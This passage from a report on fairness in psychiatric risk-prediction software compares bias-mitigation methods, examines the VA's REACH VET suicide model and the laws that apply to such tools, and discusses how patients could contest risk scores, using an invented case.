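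Reweighing assigns the same weights whether a recorded difference between groups is real or comes from uneven recording. If two groups of ward patients make threats equally often but staff log fewer of them in one group, reweighing would correctly even out the average scores, but only because the true rates are equal. It would not recover the unlogged threats, so the model would still have less information about which patients in that group are likely to make threats.

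### Constraints during training

Training normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. With a fairness constraint, it looks for the smallest error among models that treat the groups similarly enough:

minimise prediction error, subject to |gap in error rates between groups| ≤ ε

The developer chooses both the error rate to compare and the tolerance, ε. One method that Wang and colleagues tested, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a series of models, reweighting the records after each one. It then picks one of those models at random for each prediction, so the same patient could be flagged on one run and not on the next, which a clinician would find hard to explain.

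A model can also satisfy the constraint by performing worse for the group it served best. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* avoids this by minimising the highest false negative rate (the share of outcomes the model misses) in any group, instead of the difference between groups. Making the model worse for one group does not lower that rate.

Another approach lets the same predictor count differently in each group, so that psychological distress, for example, can count for more in women than in men. In *Subgroup-aware suicide risk prediction via functionally adaptive interaction regularized regression*, Afrose, Kazanis and colleagues (2026) combined this with weights that give small groups as much total influence as large ones. They used survey answers from 452,344 American adults and report smaller gaps between groups with no loss of overall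 performance.

The participants reported their own suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts, so the labels did not depend on what staff recorded. However, the questions covered the past year, so the model identified people who had already been suicidal rather than predicting who would be. The survey also leaves out prisoners and homeless people who live outside shelters.

### Group thresholds and recalibration

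A hospital that buys a finished model usually cannot retrain it, but it can choose the score above which a patient is flagged. Setting a different threshold for each racial group can equalise one error rate, but usually makes another less equal. The software also needs each patient's race when it calculates the score, and someone has to decide how to handle patients whose race is not recorded. Two patients with identical scores may be treated differently because of their race, which creates legal as well as ethical problems.

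Recalibration adjusts the scores. If only 6% of a group's patients with a score of 10% have the outcome, the software lowers their scores to match. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing* tested this on predictions of hospital admission from emergency departments. At one hospital, adjusting for race and gender separately reduced the average calibration error from 0.083 to 0.074. Adjusting for combined groups, such as Black women, reduced it to 0.065. The overall AUC barely changed.

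The method skipped groups that made up less than 0.1% of the sample, because adjusting to so few patients would mostly fit noise. Recalibrating a group's scores also cannot help much if the model ranks patients within that group poorly, as one suicide risk model did for American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

### Changing what a flag leads to

A hospital can reduce the harm from unequal errors without changing the model. For instance, when a model flags a patient as at risk of aggression, staff can talk with the patient instead of using restraint. In *Preparing for the bedside*, the hospital developing a postpartum depression model planned to respond to flags with patient education, social work referrals and lifestyle counselling. These do little harm to a woman who does not need them, so the developers could choose a threshold that missed few cases.

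This option takes staff time and doesn't help patients the model fails to flag. A service can reach those patients by offering everyone the same help, as English guidance recommends for assessment after self-harm, but that takes the most staff time.

### Tests on psychiatric records

Researchers have tested several of these methods on mental health data. In *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022) used data from 3,192 admissions to psychiatric wards in Utrecht. Their models predicted whether, after the first 14 days, a patient would receive benzodiazepines, which are sedatives that can be addictive. A hospital might use such a model to find patients at risk of taking the drugs for too long.

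The logistic regression gave women a positive prediction 79% as often as it did men. Reweighing raised this ratio to 87% and barely affected accuracy. Adding a penalty during training for relying on gender raised the ratio to 89%, but reduced balanced accuracy from 0.834 to 0.793.

Mosteiro and colleagues argue that gender should play no part in prescribing these drugs, but they did not show that the men and women on these wards needed them equally often. Their measures also count a positive prediction as an advantage, which is odd when the prediction is a warning about long-term sedative use.

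Two studies of postpartum depression had opposite results on whether reweighing works better than removing race. According to *Preparing for the bedside*, Park and colleagues found in 2021 that reweighing worked better, using data from women on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. *Preparing for the bedside* itself used records from an urban hospital and a research network, and found the opposite.

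In the hospital's 2019 data, removing race and retraining the model lowered sensitivity only from 95% to 94%. The three versions of reweighing lowered it to between 66% and 72%. At these rates, the model without race would miss about 50 of the 788 women with recorded postpartum depression, while each reweighed model would miss more than 200. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the lost sensitivity, since the AUC hardly changed.

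Even with race removed, the new model flagged non-white women only 49% as often as white women, up from 40%. That is close to the ratio for recorded diagnoses, which was 48%. The researchers acknowledge that if doctors were under-diagnosing non-white women, the new model would continue to miss them.

Shipman and Ushakova tested a constraint applied during training, using the records of 33,341 patients of NHS Talking Therapies, which provides psychological treatment in England. Without the constraint, true positive rates differed by more than 40 percentage points between age groups and more than 30 between ethnic groups. The constraint reduced the gaps by up to 84% for age, about 50% for gender and 40% for ethnicity, which would still leave 18 points of a 30-point gap. The AUC fell by about 0.01. They describe the loss of accuracy as minimal but give no figure for it.

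The largest test is the opioid study, with 366,825 treatment episodes. Its best model was only moderately accurate, with an AUC of 0.69. Among patients who did not leave early, the published ratios imply that the model wrongly predicted early departure for about 57% of Black patients and about 30% of white patients. Reweighing, the training constraint and group thresholds all reduced this gap to less than five percentage points.

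These improvements often raised the error rate for at least one group. Group thresholds reduced false alarms for Black patients but increased them for white patients, and in some cases they increased false alarms for both groups. The thresholds also worked poorly on a neural network, where a gap of about 20 points remained. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold.

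Whether a false alarm hurts anyone in this study depends on how the clinic responds. If the clinic responded with reminders and peer support, Black patients would receive more help than white patients. But the models also overestimated Black patients' chances of staying for more than 180 days. A clinic that gave extra help to people with a low predicted chance of staying might therefore overlook Black patients who needed it.

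| Test | Method | Effect on the gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosteiro and colleagues | Reweighing | Women's positive predictions relative to men's: 79% to 87% | Balanced accuracy 0.834 to 0.830 |
| Mosteiro and colleagues | Penalty during training | 79% to 89% | Balanced accuracy 0.834 to 0.793 |
| *Preparing for the bedside* | Removing race | Non-white women's flags relative to white women's: 40% to 49% | Sensitivity 95% to 94% |
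| *Preparing for the bedside* | Reweighing | 40% to 47–50% | Sensitivity 95% to 66–72% |
| Shipman and Ushakova | Constraint during training | Gap in true positive rates cut by 40% (ethnicity) to 84% (age) | AUC about 0.01 lower |
| Wang and colleagues | Reweighing | Black–white gap in false positive rates: 27 points to 3 | Often more errors for at least one group |
| Wang and colleagues | Constraint during training | 27 points to 4 | Often more errors for at least one group |
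| Wang and colleagues | Group thresholds | 27 points to 1 | More false alarms for white patients |

All four tests used real patients' past records, and none affected anyone's care. They show that developers can narrow a measured gap, often with little loss of overall accuracy. Nobody has yet shown that doing so improves treatment for the patients concerned.

### How REACH VET selects veterans

REACH VET, the US Department of Veterans Affairs' suicide-risk model, is the main example of a psychiatric tool whose operators changed it after public complaints of bias. McCarthy describes in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* how the VA built the original model. Researchers used records from 2009 to 2011 to compare patients who died by suicide in a given month with a 1% sample of those who survived that month. Their first model had 381 variables.

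Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor, then helped to cut the number of predictors to 61, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*. He used penalised regression, which removes predictors that add little to overall accuracy.

McCarthy describes the monthly list as the top 0.1% of patients by predicted risk at each local facility, so a veteran flagged at one hospital might not be flagged with the same score at another. By September 2021, clinicians had tried to contact 99% of flagged veterans, and 89% of those attempts succeeded. A follow-up evaluation, like the first, found no effect on deaths.

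Because a flag leads to an offer of help that the veteran can refuse, the main risk of unfairness is that the model fails to flag people in some groups.

### The 2024 investigation

An investigation published in 2024 as The Fuller Project's *Artificial Intelligence* and The Markup's *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* examined the VA's suicide prevention algorithm. Documents showed that the model gave extra weight to being a white man, and to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male". No group of women received similar priority. Its 61 variables also left out military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence, both linked to suicide among women veterans. About one in three women and one in 50 men tell the VA that they experienced sexual trauma in the military.

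Matthew Miller, then the VA's head of suicide prevention, said the agency had considered sexual trauma but found it was not among the most powerful predictors. Divorce and widowhood had predicted suicide in men but not in women. The VA also said that male veterans have a considerably higher suicide rate than female veterans, although the rate among women rose 24% between 2020 and 2021.

Even if Miller's explanation is accurate, women could still be worse off. Only about 800,000 of the VA's nine million patients were women, so a factor that matters mostly for women might greatly improve predictions for them but add little to overall accuracy. A method that keeps only the strongest overall predictors would then discard it.

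However, the investigation examined the model's inputs, not its errors. A higher score for men can be correct if their risk is higher. Testing whether the model failed women requires comparing the share of suicides or attempts it caught in each sex. The VA declined to give the reporters data on the veterans it had flagged.

### What changed in version 2.0

The VA said in 2024 that it was already revising the model and would test the new version for bias before using it. According to Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024), the agency was considering pregnancy, endometriosis and ovarian cysts as well as sexual trauma and partner violence.

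Some members of Congress wanted to require the change by law. The Markup's *Bill Would Force V.A. to Overhaul Suicide Prevention Algorithm* (2024) describes a bill by Senator Jon Tester that would have given the VA 60 days to add the two factors. A 2025 bill, the BRAVE Act, would also have required risk factors relevant to women, according to the Wounded Warrior Project (2025), a veterans' charity.

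The VA began using version 2.0 in June 2025. The new model includes sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Its developers used data on more than seven million veterans from 2016 to 2019, before the sharp rise in women's suicides.

Adding sexual trauma to the model helps only with veterans whose records include it. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* cites anonymous surveys suggesting that more than two in three women veterans may have experienced sexual trauma, about twice the share who tell the VA.

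Little is publicly known about how well version 2.0 works for different groups. The summary from Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls the model's performance equitable but gives no figures by race or sex. The VA told Government Executive that it was testing candidate models for fairness across key groups, but gave no results.

Answering the question from deaths alone will be slow, because so few flagged patients die by suicide in any month. Suicide attempts would provide more data but are harder to count.

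### Whether to remove race

The argument for removing race from REACH VET is strong. If being white raises a veteran's score, a Black veteran with an otherwise identical record is less likely to get a call. Recorded suicide rates are lower among Black patients, but coroners may misclassify some of their suicides as accidents, and using race as an input can carry that error into the scores. Even with race as an input, the old model was more likely to give low scores to Black veterans who died by suicide than to white veterans who did.

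Clinicians also cannot do much with race as a reason for flagging a patient. The hospital reviewers of the postpartum depression model worried that clinicians would not know how to interpret or act on it. Removing race from a model often reduces its accuracy only slightly, as both that study and the opioid study found.

The main argument against removal is that it may achieve little. In the opioid study, the gaps between groups persisted after race, ethnicity, age and sex were removed from the models, probably because other variables carried similar information. REACH VET 2.0 includes predictors that describe the area where a veteran lives, and these could also carry such information.

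Removing race as a predictor can also make predictions less accurate for some groups. If two racial groups have different suicide rates and the other predictors do not account for the difference, a model without race will overestimate risk in one group and underestimate it in the other. Underestimating risk could harm a group with a high rate, which might include some Native American veterans.

REACH VET flags a fixed 0.1% of patients, so changing its inputs changes who gets help, and each veteran added to the list displaces another. The VA could avoid displacing anyone by flagging more people, but its coordinators would need more time. Whichever inputs it chooses, the VA should keep race in its records, because auditors cannot compare racial groups without it.

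### Federal law in the United States

American hospitals must look for discriminatory tools under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health care. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies that ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper checklists such as the DASA as well as software. The rule covers organisations that receive HHS funding, which include most hospitals but not the VA.

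These organisations must not use such tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

The duty to identify tools depends on which inputs they use. A model that used police admission and housing but none of the listed characteristics could fall outside this duty, even if it raised far more false alarms about Black patients. The general ban on discrimination would still apply. In practice, few psychiatric models are likely to fall outside the duty, because most use age or sex, and a psychiatric diagnosis arguably measures disability.

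The rule does not require a fairness audit or set a maximum acceptable gap. HHS has said that what counts as reasonable depends partly on an organisation's size and resources and on what the developer told it about the tool. Hospitals may learn less from developers once the federal model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026.

The federal government has meanwhile begun to limit the use of *disparate impact*, one of the main legal grounds for challenging biased algorithms. A practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but harms one group more than another. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations against disparate impact. In December 2025, the Department of Justice removed disparate impact from its regulations on race discrimination by organisations it funds.

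The order did not repeal Section 1557, but it makes federal action less likely when a tool that does not use race still makes more errors about one racial group. Patients have limited power to act themselves. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under the main federal law on race discrimination by federally funded organisations, and courts have disagreed about whether Section 1557 gives them more rights.

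This affects which fixes a hospital is likely to choose. Setting different thresholds by race treats people differently because of race, and federal officials still pursue that kind of discrimination. Removing race from the algorithm is legally safer, even when it leaves the gap in place.

VA tools come under separate rules for federal agencies. Nextgov reports that the Trump administration withdrew the previous administration's AI guidance but in April 2025 told agencies to keep minimum risk-management practices for systems with significant effects.

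### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

Developers cannot check a model for racial bias without data on race, which European data-protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 10 of the EU AI Act, which addresses this conflict, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.

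Article 10(5) allows developers to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit who can see the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. They must also record why they needed it.

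Article 10 lets developers use data such as ethnicity but does not require hospitals to record it. The permission therefore does not help when the data is missing, as ethnicity often was at the Dutch institution GGzE.

The original wording also limits the permission to high-risk systems and their developers. A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients might not be covered and would then have to rely on general data-protection law. The European Commission's first proposal for the Digital Omnibus, in November 2025, would have extended the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The duties in Article 10 do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems.

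Deleting the data after correction could make later checks harder. A model's errors can change when staff start to record incidents differently or the hospital admits different patients, and the developer would then need to obtain sensitive data again.

### Equality duties in England

English public bodies, including the NHS trusts that run hospitals and mental health services, already have to consider whether their software is biased. The *public sector equality duty*, in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity.

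The Court of Appeal applied the duty to an algorithm in 2020, in a case that Ed Bridges brought against South Wales Police over live facial recognition. The police had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Its manufacturer had refused to disclose details of the training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court accepted that the company might have good reasons for secrecy, but held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty.

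The court found that the police broke the law by failing to check whether the software was biased, but it did not find that the software was biased. An NHS trust that bought a suicide-risk tool and relied on the vendor's assurance that it was fair would be in a similar position. But the duty concerns how a public body makes decisions, so a trust that investigated a gap properly could still decide to use the tool.

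Under the Equality Act, using a tool that puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage may be indirect discrimination, unless the trust can show that doing so is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Setting separate thresholds by race risks being direct discrimination, which a trust generally cannot justify in this way. The Act allows proportionate positive action to overcome a group's disadvantage, but it is uncertain whether that would cover a lower threshold for offering help.

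Mental health trusts must also follow the Patient and Carer Race Equality Framework, which NHS England published in 2023. It came out of a review of the Mental Health Act, under which clinicians in England detain Black people more than three times as often as white people. The framework makes trust leaders responsible for reducing racial inequalities, sets standards for trusts' work with ethnic minority communities, and requires trusts to have a way for patients and carers to give feedback. NHS England expected trusts to have it in place by the end of March 2025.

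NHS England did not design the framework for algorithms, and it sets no limits on their error rates. But trusts that monitor restraint and detention by ethnicity could use the same data to see whether a new tool widens the differences between ethnic groups. Patients' feedback could reveal problems that the records miss, such as staff becoming more guarded with people the software has flagged.

### Ewert v. Canada

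The Supreme Court of Canada considered a similar failure to check psychological tests in *Ewert v. Canada* (2018). Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, challenged five tools that the federal prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. They included the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised and the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which forensic psychiatrists also use. Ewert argued that nobody had shown the tools were valid for Indigenous prisoners. Poor scores could affect a prisoner's security level and chances of parole.

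Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure the information it uses about prisoners is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. The court held, by seven votes to two, that this duty covers test results and that the service had broken the law. The service had known of concerns about the tools since 2000 but kept using them without finding out whether they were accurate for Indigenous people. The dissenting judges thought the law required accurate records, such as a correctly entered score, but not proof that the test itself was valid.

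Ewert's constitutional claims failed. There was too little evidence that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners for the court to find unequal treatment, partly because the prison service had not done the research. Ewert succeeded only under the accuracy law, which made the service responsible for checking the tools.

The court declared that the prison service had failed in its duty, but it did not ban the tools. It said that to keep using them, the service had to research whether they worked differently for Indigenous people. Depending on the results, the service might have to change the tools or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. The ruling interprets a law on prisons, so it does not bind Canadian hospitals.

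## How a patient could contest a score

Jeffrey Ewert won his case 18 years after the Canadian prison service first learned of concerns about its tests. A psychiatric patient who objects to a risk score usually just wants someone to reconsider that one result before staff act on it. Researchers have worked on contestable software for about a decade, but they began with the professionals who use it rather than patients.

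### From therapists to patients

In 2017, Tad Hirsch and colleagues described software that analyses recordings of therapy sessions and rates the therapist. Because such software can easily misjudge a conversation, and a poor rating could damage a career, they wanted developers to release it in stages and improve it with therapists' feedback. They also wanted therapists to be able to trace a rating back to the transcript, and to record a disagreement or add context the software had missed.

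*Shaping Our Tools* (Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli, 2019) extended the idea to other professionals who use decision-support software. It argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability, and that it needs rules for questioning a system's results as well as good design.

These proposals suit people who can open the software and challenge its output as experts. A patient has usually never seen the software and may not know it exists. In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, Ploug and Holm (2020) ask what a patient would need instead. They point out that software is designed before anyone receives a result, so making the design contestable does not settle what a particular patient may demand afterwards.

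### The information a patient would need

Ploug and Holm start from European data-protection law, which gives people a right to contest some automated decisions. Being allowed to say "I disagree" is worth little, they argue, unless the patient knows enough to make the disagreement effective. They therefore define an explainable diagnosis as one that a patient can effectively contest. They name four things a patient might contest and work out what information each would require, 13 items in all:

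| What the patient contests | Interest at stake | Information the patient could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Use of personal data | Privacy and protection from harm | Types of data; their sources |
| Bias | Protection from discrimination | Training data; who labelled them; tests for bias |
| Performance | Protection from harm | Accuracy; how the developer tested it; the most important inputs; alternative conclusions; what would prompt a new decision |
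| Division of labour | Protection from harm | What the software did; what clinicians did; who is responsible |

None of this requires anyone to follow the model's calculations step by step, so a hospital could comply and still use an accurate but opaque model. Ploug and Holm think clinicians should face similar demands, since clinicians can also be biased and cannot fully explain their own reasoning.

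They do not expect hospitals to give every patient all 13 items. They suppose most patients will accept the clinician's explanation. But hospitals should always tell a patient when the clinician has used advice from software. Hospitals and developers should have the other information ready, and staff should know how to help a patient judge whether there is a case for contesting the score.

Ploug and Holm assume that health care serves the patient's best interest, but they accept that the requirements could reasonably be stronger where interests conflict, as in courts or lending. An aggression flag creates such a conflict, because staff use it partly to protect themselves and other patients, and the flagged patient may be secluded. By their reasoning, the 13 items are necessary but not sufficient in this case.

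The claim that few patients will want to contest a result is presented without evidence. Detained patients have more reason than most to contest one, and a hospital that received no challenges could not conclude that its patients were satisfied. Patients might not know about the score, or might fear annoying the staff who decide when they can leave.

Ploug and Holm also think it makes little sense to contest a diagnosis merely because the software performs poorly in general, since poor performance does not show what the clinician should have considered instead. Their argument is less convincing for risk flags. At CAMH, the Toronto psychiatric hospital, most of the aggression model's flags were false alarms, which is reason enough not to restrain anyone because of a flag.

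A larger gap is that the list covers the information a patient receives but not the procedure for contesting a score. The patient learns from the last item who is responsible for the decision, but nothing obliges that person to reply, or to reply in time.

### Two ways a flag can be wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two kinds of error. Let y be 1 if the outcome will occur and 0 if it will not, let x be the person's true data, and let τ be the threshold for a flag:

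- A *normatively* correct tool flags a person exactly when y = 1.
- An *epistemically* correct tool flags a person exactly when the probability that y = 1, given x, is above τ.

A bank that refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it has made a normative error, but not an epistemic one if the applicant's data did indicate a high risk of default. Freiesleben and colleagues consider a normative error the stronger reason to reverse a decision, because the bank's aim is to lend to people who will repay.

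That ranking works badly when the outcome is rare. Even if the Vanderbilt suicide-risk model's predictions were accurate, about 97 of every 100 patients it flagged would not attempt suicide in the next 30 days. Nearly all of them could truthfully call the flag a normative error, but the hospital could defend it because it deliberately flags anyone with a risk of 2% or more. Patients also cannot prove in advance that they will not attempt suicide. It is more practical for them to contest the data, the model or what staff do with the flag.

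### Grounds for a challenge

A patient could challenge a score on at least five grounds:

| Ground | Example | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong fact | The record blames the patient for an assault that someone else committed | The original incident form |
| An irrelevant feature | The score rises because the patient has complained about staff | A test showing that the complaint changes the score |
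| A tool not valid for people like the patient | Nobody has tested the tool on people with learning disabilities | Validation results for that group |
| A wrong conclusion | The patient's earlier violence occurred during a delirium that has since cleared | Facts the software did not use |
| An unjust use | Staff seclude the patient because of a flag meant to prompt a conversation | Hospital policy and the tool's error rate |

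The simplest ground for contesting a score is a factual error in the data behind it. If correcting the error would remove the flag, a hospital that trusts its own model has no good reason to keep it. Patients can find such errors most easily by reading the entries that the software used. Huang and Grote (2026) make this point in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* with the example of a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. An explanation might happen to include the ratio, but asking the applicant to check the record would reliably find the error.

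To object to an irrelevant feature, a patient has to show both that it affected the score and that it should not have. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled jobs after personality tests. He needed to show that better test results would have got him an interview, that his results were connected to his disorder, and that the disorder did not affect his work. He had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. This objection is harder to make in psychiatry, where a diagnosis may legitimately predict the outcome.

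A tool can be accurate in general and still unsuitable for one person. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, software predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan and vegan diets tend to be low in iron. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can contest the prediction on these grounds only if he knows some medicine. A patient who suspects that a tool fails for a whole group needs validation results, which only the hospital or developer is likely to have.

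Freiesleben and colleagues suggest another way to show that a model may be wrong about one person. Developers can usually build many models that perform about equally well on the same data but disagree about some individuals. Suppose a hospital trains 100 such models, and 70 flag a patient while 30 do not. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong, depending on whether the patient's data justify a flag. Unless the hospital has a reason to prefer the model it uses, there is therefore at least a 30% chance that this model is wrong about the patient. A hospital that buys a finished product could not run this test itself, but the developer could.

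A patient can also accept that the score was reasonable given the software's data, but point to facts missing from that data. Freiesleben and colleagues call this *overruling evidence*, and compare it to the early drafts a student might produce to answer an accusation of cheating. They prove that, with ideal models, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. In practice, nobody can calculate how the model would have used a fact it was not built to consider, so the patient has to persuade a clinician.

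Neither paper has much on unjust use. Freiesleben and colleagues set ethical objections aside. Huang and Grote leave most objections to using a model at all to experts and institutions, because those objections concern everyone the model scores. But a patient placed in seclusion because of a flag has a personal complaint about how staff used it, even if every fact and calculation was correct.

Huang and Grote also separate the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. They require only evidence of a serious possibility of error, which is enough to start a review. That standard seems right for psychiatric patients, because the hospital holds most of the evidence and a review is a small burden compared with a night in seclusion.

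Their analysis assumes a fully automated decision, which they admit is often unrealistic. When a clinician decides, the patient also needs to know what difference the score made, because a wrong score may not have affected the decision and a clinician may have misused a correct one.

### What an explanation can prove

Explanations can help a patient find grounds for a challenge, but they are weak evidence alone. For example, LIME, which approximates a model with a simpler one near the patient's data, might indicate that more episodes of self-harm would lower the patient's suicide risk. The patient may rightly find this absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict can show, at most, that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases. Most models make such errors, and this patient's score could still be correct.

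Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the result, also let the hospital choose among many true explanations. It could tell a patient that they would have avoided a flag if they had been ten years older, without mentioning that they would also have avoided it if they had been white. Huang and Grote argue that a patient should be able to rely on the second explanation even if the first involves a smaller change.

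Checking for discrimination can take many tests. A model might score a Black woman differently from a white man even if changing only race or only sex has no effect on the score. With three characteristics that each have two values, there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with six there are 63.

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own questions. The limit would make it harder to copy the model or extract private information from it. A case worker who knows the software and earlier disputes would help choose the questions. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited testing of this kind. In a hospital, a patient might ask what their score would be without the police admission, with a different ethnicity, or without an incident they dispute. The case workers would cost money, and neither paper tests the proposal on real disputes.

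### Why advice on changing a score fails

Much of the research on responding to algorithms concerns *recourse*, or advice on how to get a better result next time. A rejected job applicant might learn from software, for instance, that one more internship would have led to an interview. Huang and Grote explain that recourse presupposes that the original decision was sound and leaves the person to do the work of changing the result. A person who contests a decision, by contrast, suspects that it was wrong.

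Recourse does little to help patients whose scores depend on past admissions or trauma, which they cannot change. The VA's current suicide-risk model, for example, uses military sexual trauma as a predictor. A veteran cannot act on being told that her score would be lower if nobody had assaulted her, and she might take it as blame.

Inputs that patients can change may cause worse problems than those they can't. Someone could probably lower a future suicide-risk score by staying away from the emergency department in a crisis, or by not telling a doctor about suicidal thoughts. The score would fall because the record contained less information, while the person's actual risk stayed the same or rose.

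Some patients will want a higher score because a low one has put them further down a waiting list. Advice on raising a score could encourage them to exaggerate their symptoms or wait until they are worse. They would do better to point out relevant information the software did not have, such as a suicide attempt they never reported.

### An invented case

Ruth is 34 and severely depressed. A neighbour who has not seen her for four days asks the police to check on her. The officers find her hungry and frightened, and she agrees to let them drive her to a psychiatric hospital. A nurse ticks the box for arrival with the police and copies "disturbance at address" from the police log. A clerk then codes this phrase as a history of violence.

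The ward's software estimates each patient's risk of an aggressive incident over the next 24 hours and flags anyone at 5% or more. Its formula is:

log-odds = −3.5 + 1.0 × history of violence + 0.9 × police admission

| Version of Ruth's record | Log-odds | Risk | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As staff entered it | −1.6 | 16.8% | Yes |
| Without the history of violence | −2.6 | 6.9% | Yes |
| Without the police admission as well | −3.5 | 2.9% | No |

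A nurse tells Ruth that software has flagged her, so staff plan to watch her more closely. She would not learn this from a general notice on the wall, and a letter would arrive too late. If she is too distressed to take it in, the nurse records the delay and tries again later.

Ruth gets access to the two entries that raised her score, their sources, and how often the software's flags are wrong. She recognises at once that the history of violence attributed to her is a mistake, which the percentage score alone would not have revealed.

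A staff member with authority to change the record phones the police, who confirm that the visit was a welfare check and that nobody reported an offence. The correction takes one call and does not require anyone to judge Ruth's state of mind. If the police could not answer that day, staff could mark the entry as disputed and run the software without it.

Re-scoring lowers Ruth's estimated risk to 6.9%, which is still above the threshold. A hospital that offered only correction would stop here, because the remaining entry, that the police brought her in, is true. But the form has a single box for all police admissions, so a welfare check raises the score as much as an arrest. Clearing the box gives 2.9%, but that may not be her true risk either, because the hospital has never recorded how often patients who arrive after welfare checks become aggressive.

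**Independent review.** A senior clinician who had no part in the original decision speaks to Ruth and to the nurse who admitted her. The reviewer can consider why the police came, which the software cannot, and can overrule the flag. In this case, the reviewer ends the closer observation and asks the developer to separate welfare checks from other police admissions. That change could also help patients who never contest their scores.

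**Repair of the record.** By now, staff have written "high risk of aggression" in the nursing notes and in a draft letter to Ruth's family doctor, and deleting the flag would not remove it from either. The notes also show that staff watched her closely, which a future model might treat as a sign of danger, as the Dutch violence models did with mentions of seclusion. The hospital therefore has to correct every copy and label the entries that resulted from the flag. It should also keep an account of the original mistake, so that Ruth can show what happened if she complains.

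### Obstacles in psychiatry

Ruth's case goes smoothly because the nurse believes her enough to make a phone call. Psychiatrists call a patient's awareness of being ill *insight*, and they often treat poor insight as a symptom. A patient who says "I'm not dangerous, your computer is wrong" may therefore seem to confirm that the flag is needed. Some patients are mistaken about their condition, so staff cannot accept every objection. But staff can check a disputed fact without deciding whether the patient has insight, so a factual error is the safest ground on which a psychiatric patient can contest a score.

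A patient who objects angrily to a DASA rating may get a higher one the next day, because the checklist's items include irritability and being easily angered when staff refuse a request. To prevent this, a ward could have someone other than the rating nurse hear the objection and record it separately from the patient's behaviour.

Patients may be detained, sedated or too unwell to follow an explanation. They depend on the staff whose judgement they would be questioning, and they may have no phone or private place to ask for advice. An independent advocate could contest the score for them. Patients should also be able to contest it after recovering, because the score may remain in their record and affect their care years later.

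A prediction that covers the next 24 hours expires before most complaints procedures begin. By then, the immediate harm, such as a night in seclusion, is over and cannot be undone. A hospital therefore needs a quick review for restrictions that are still in force and a slower one for the patient's record.

Asking the patient about the flag before acting on it would help. *Contestability on the Margins*, from the Harvard computing research centre CRCS, found that challenging decisions by public services was burdensome, and that applicants might not succeed without support. Some procedures prevented wrong refusals. In the United States, for instance, some applicants could explain their circumstances before officials decided whether to refuse them because of a criminal record. A nurse could likewise ask every flagged patient why the police had come, and Ruth might then not have needed a review.

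People outside health care also want more than information. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes about contesting algorithmic decisions. The interviewees asked for help making sense of a decision, support in challenging it and clarity about who was responsible. People in a psychiatric crisis probably have a greater need for these things.

### Whether clinicians believe the score or the patient

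The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term *testimonial injustice* for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word too little weight. It is one form of *epistemic injustice*, which wrongs a person as a source of knowledge. Psychiatric patients are especially exposed to it because people often assume that a mental illness makes everything a patient says unreliable.

Giorgia Pozzi argued in 2023 that risk scores can add to this injustice, using opioid-risk scores such as NarxCare's as the main example. A doctor may treat a high score as objective and the patient's account as the excuse of someone seeking drugs. The patient then struggles to contest the score because it has already made them less believable. In the same year, Melissa McCradden and colleagues warned that psychiatrists may feel obliged to align their judgement with an AI system's output, which could harm patients'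 treatment and rights. They recommend epistemic humility, which means that clinicians should recognise the limits of their own knowledge and of the software.

Current tools are not nearly reliable enough to justify believing a score over a patient, though a doctor would be right to give more weight to a far more reliable score. If every patient flagged by the CAMH model had said "I will not be aggressive", about five in six would have been right according to the hospital's records, although staff may have prevented some incidents.

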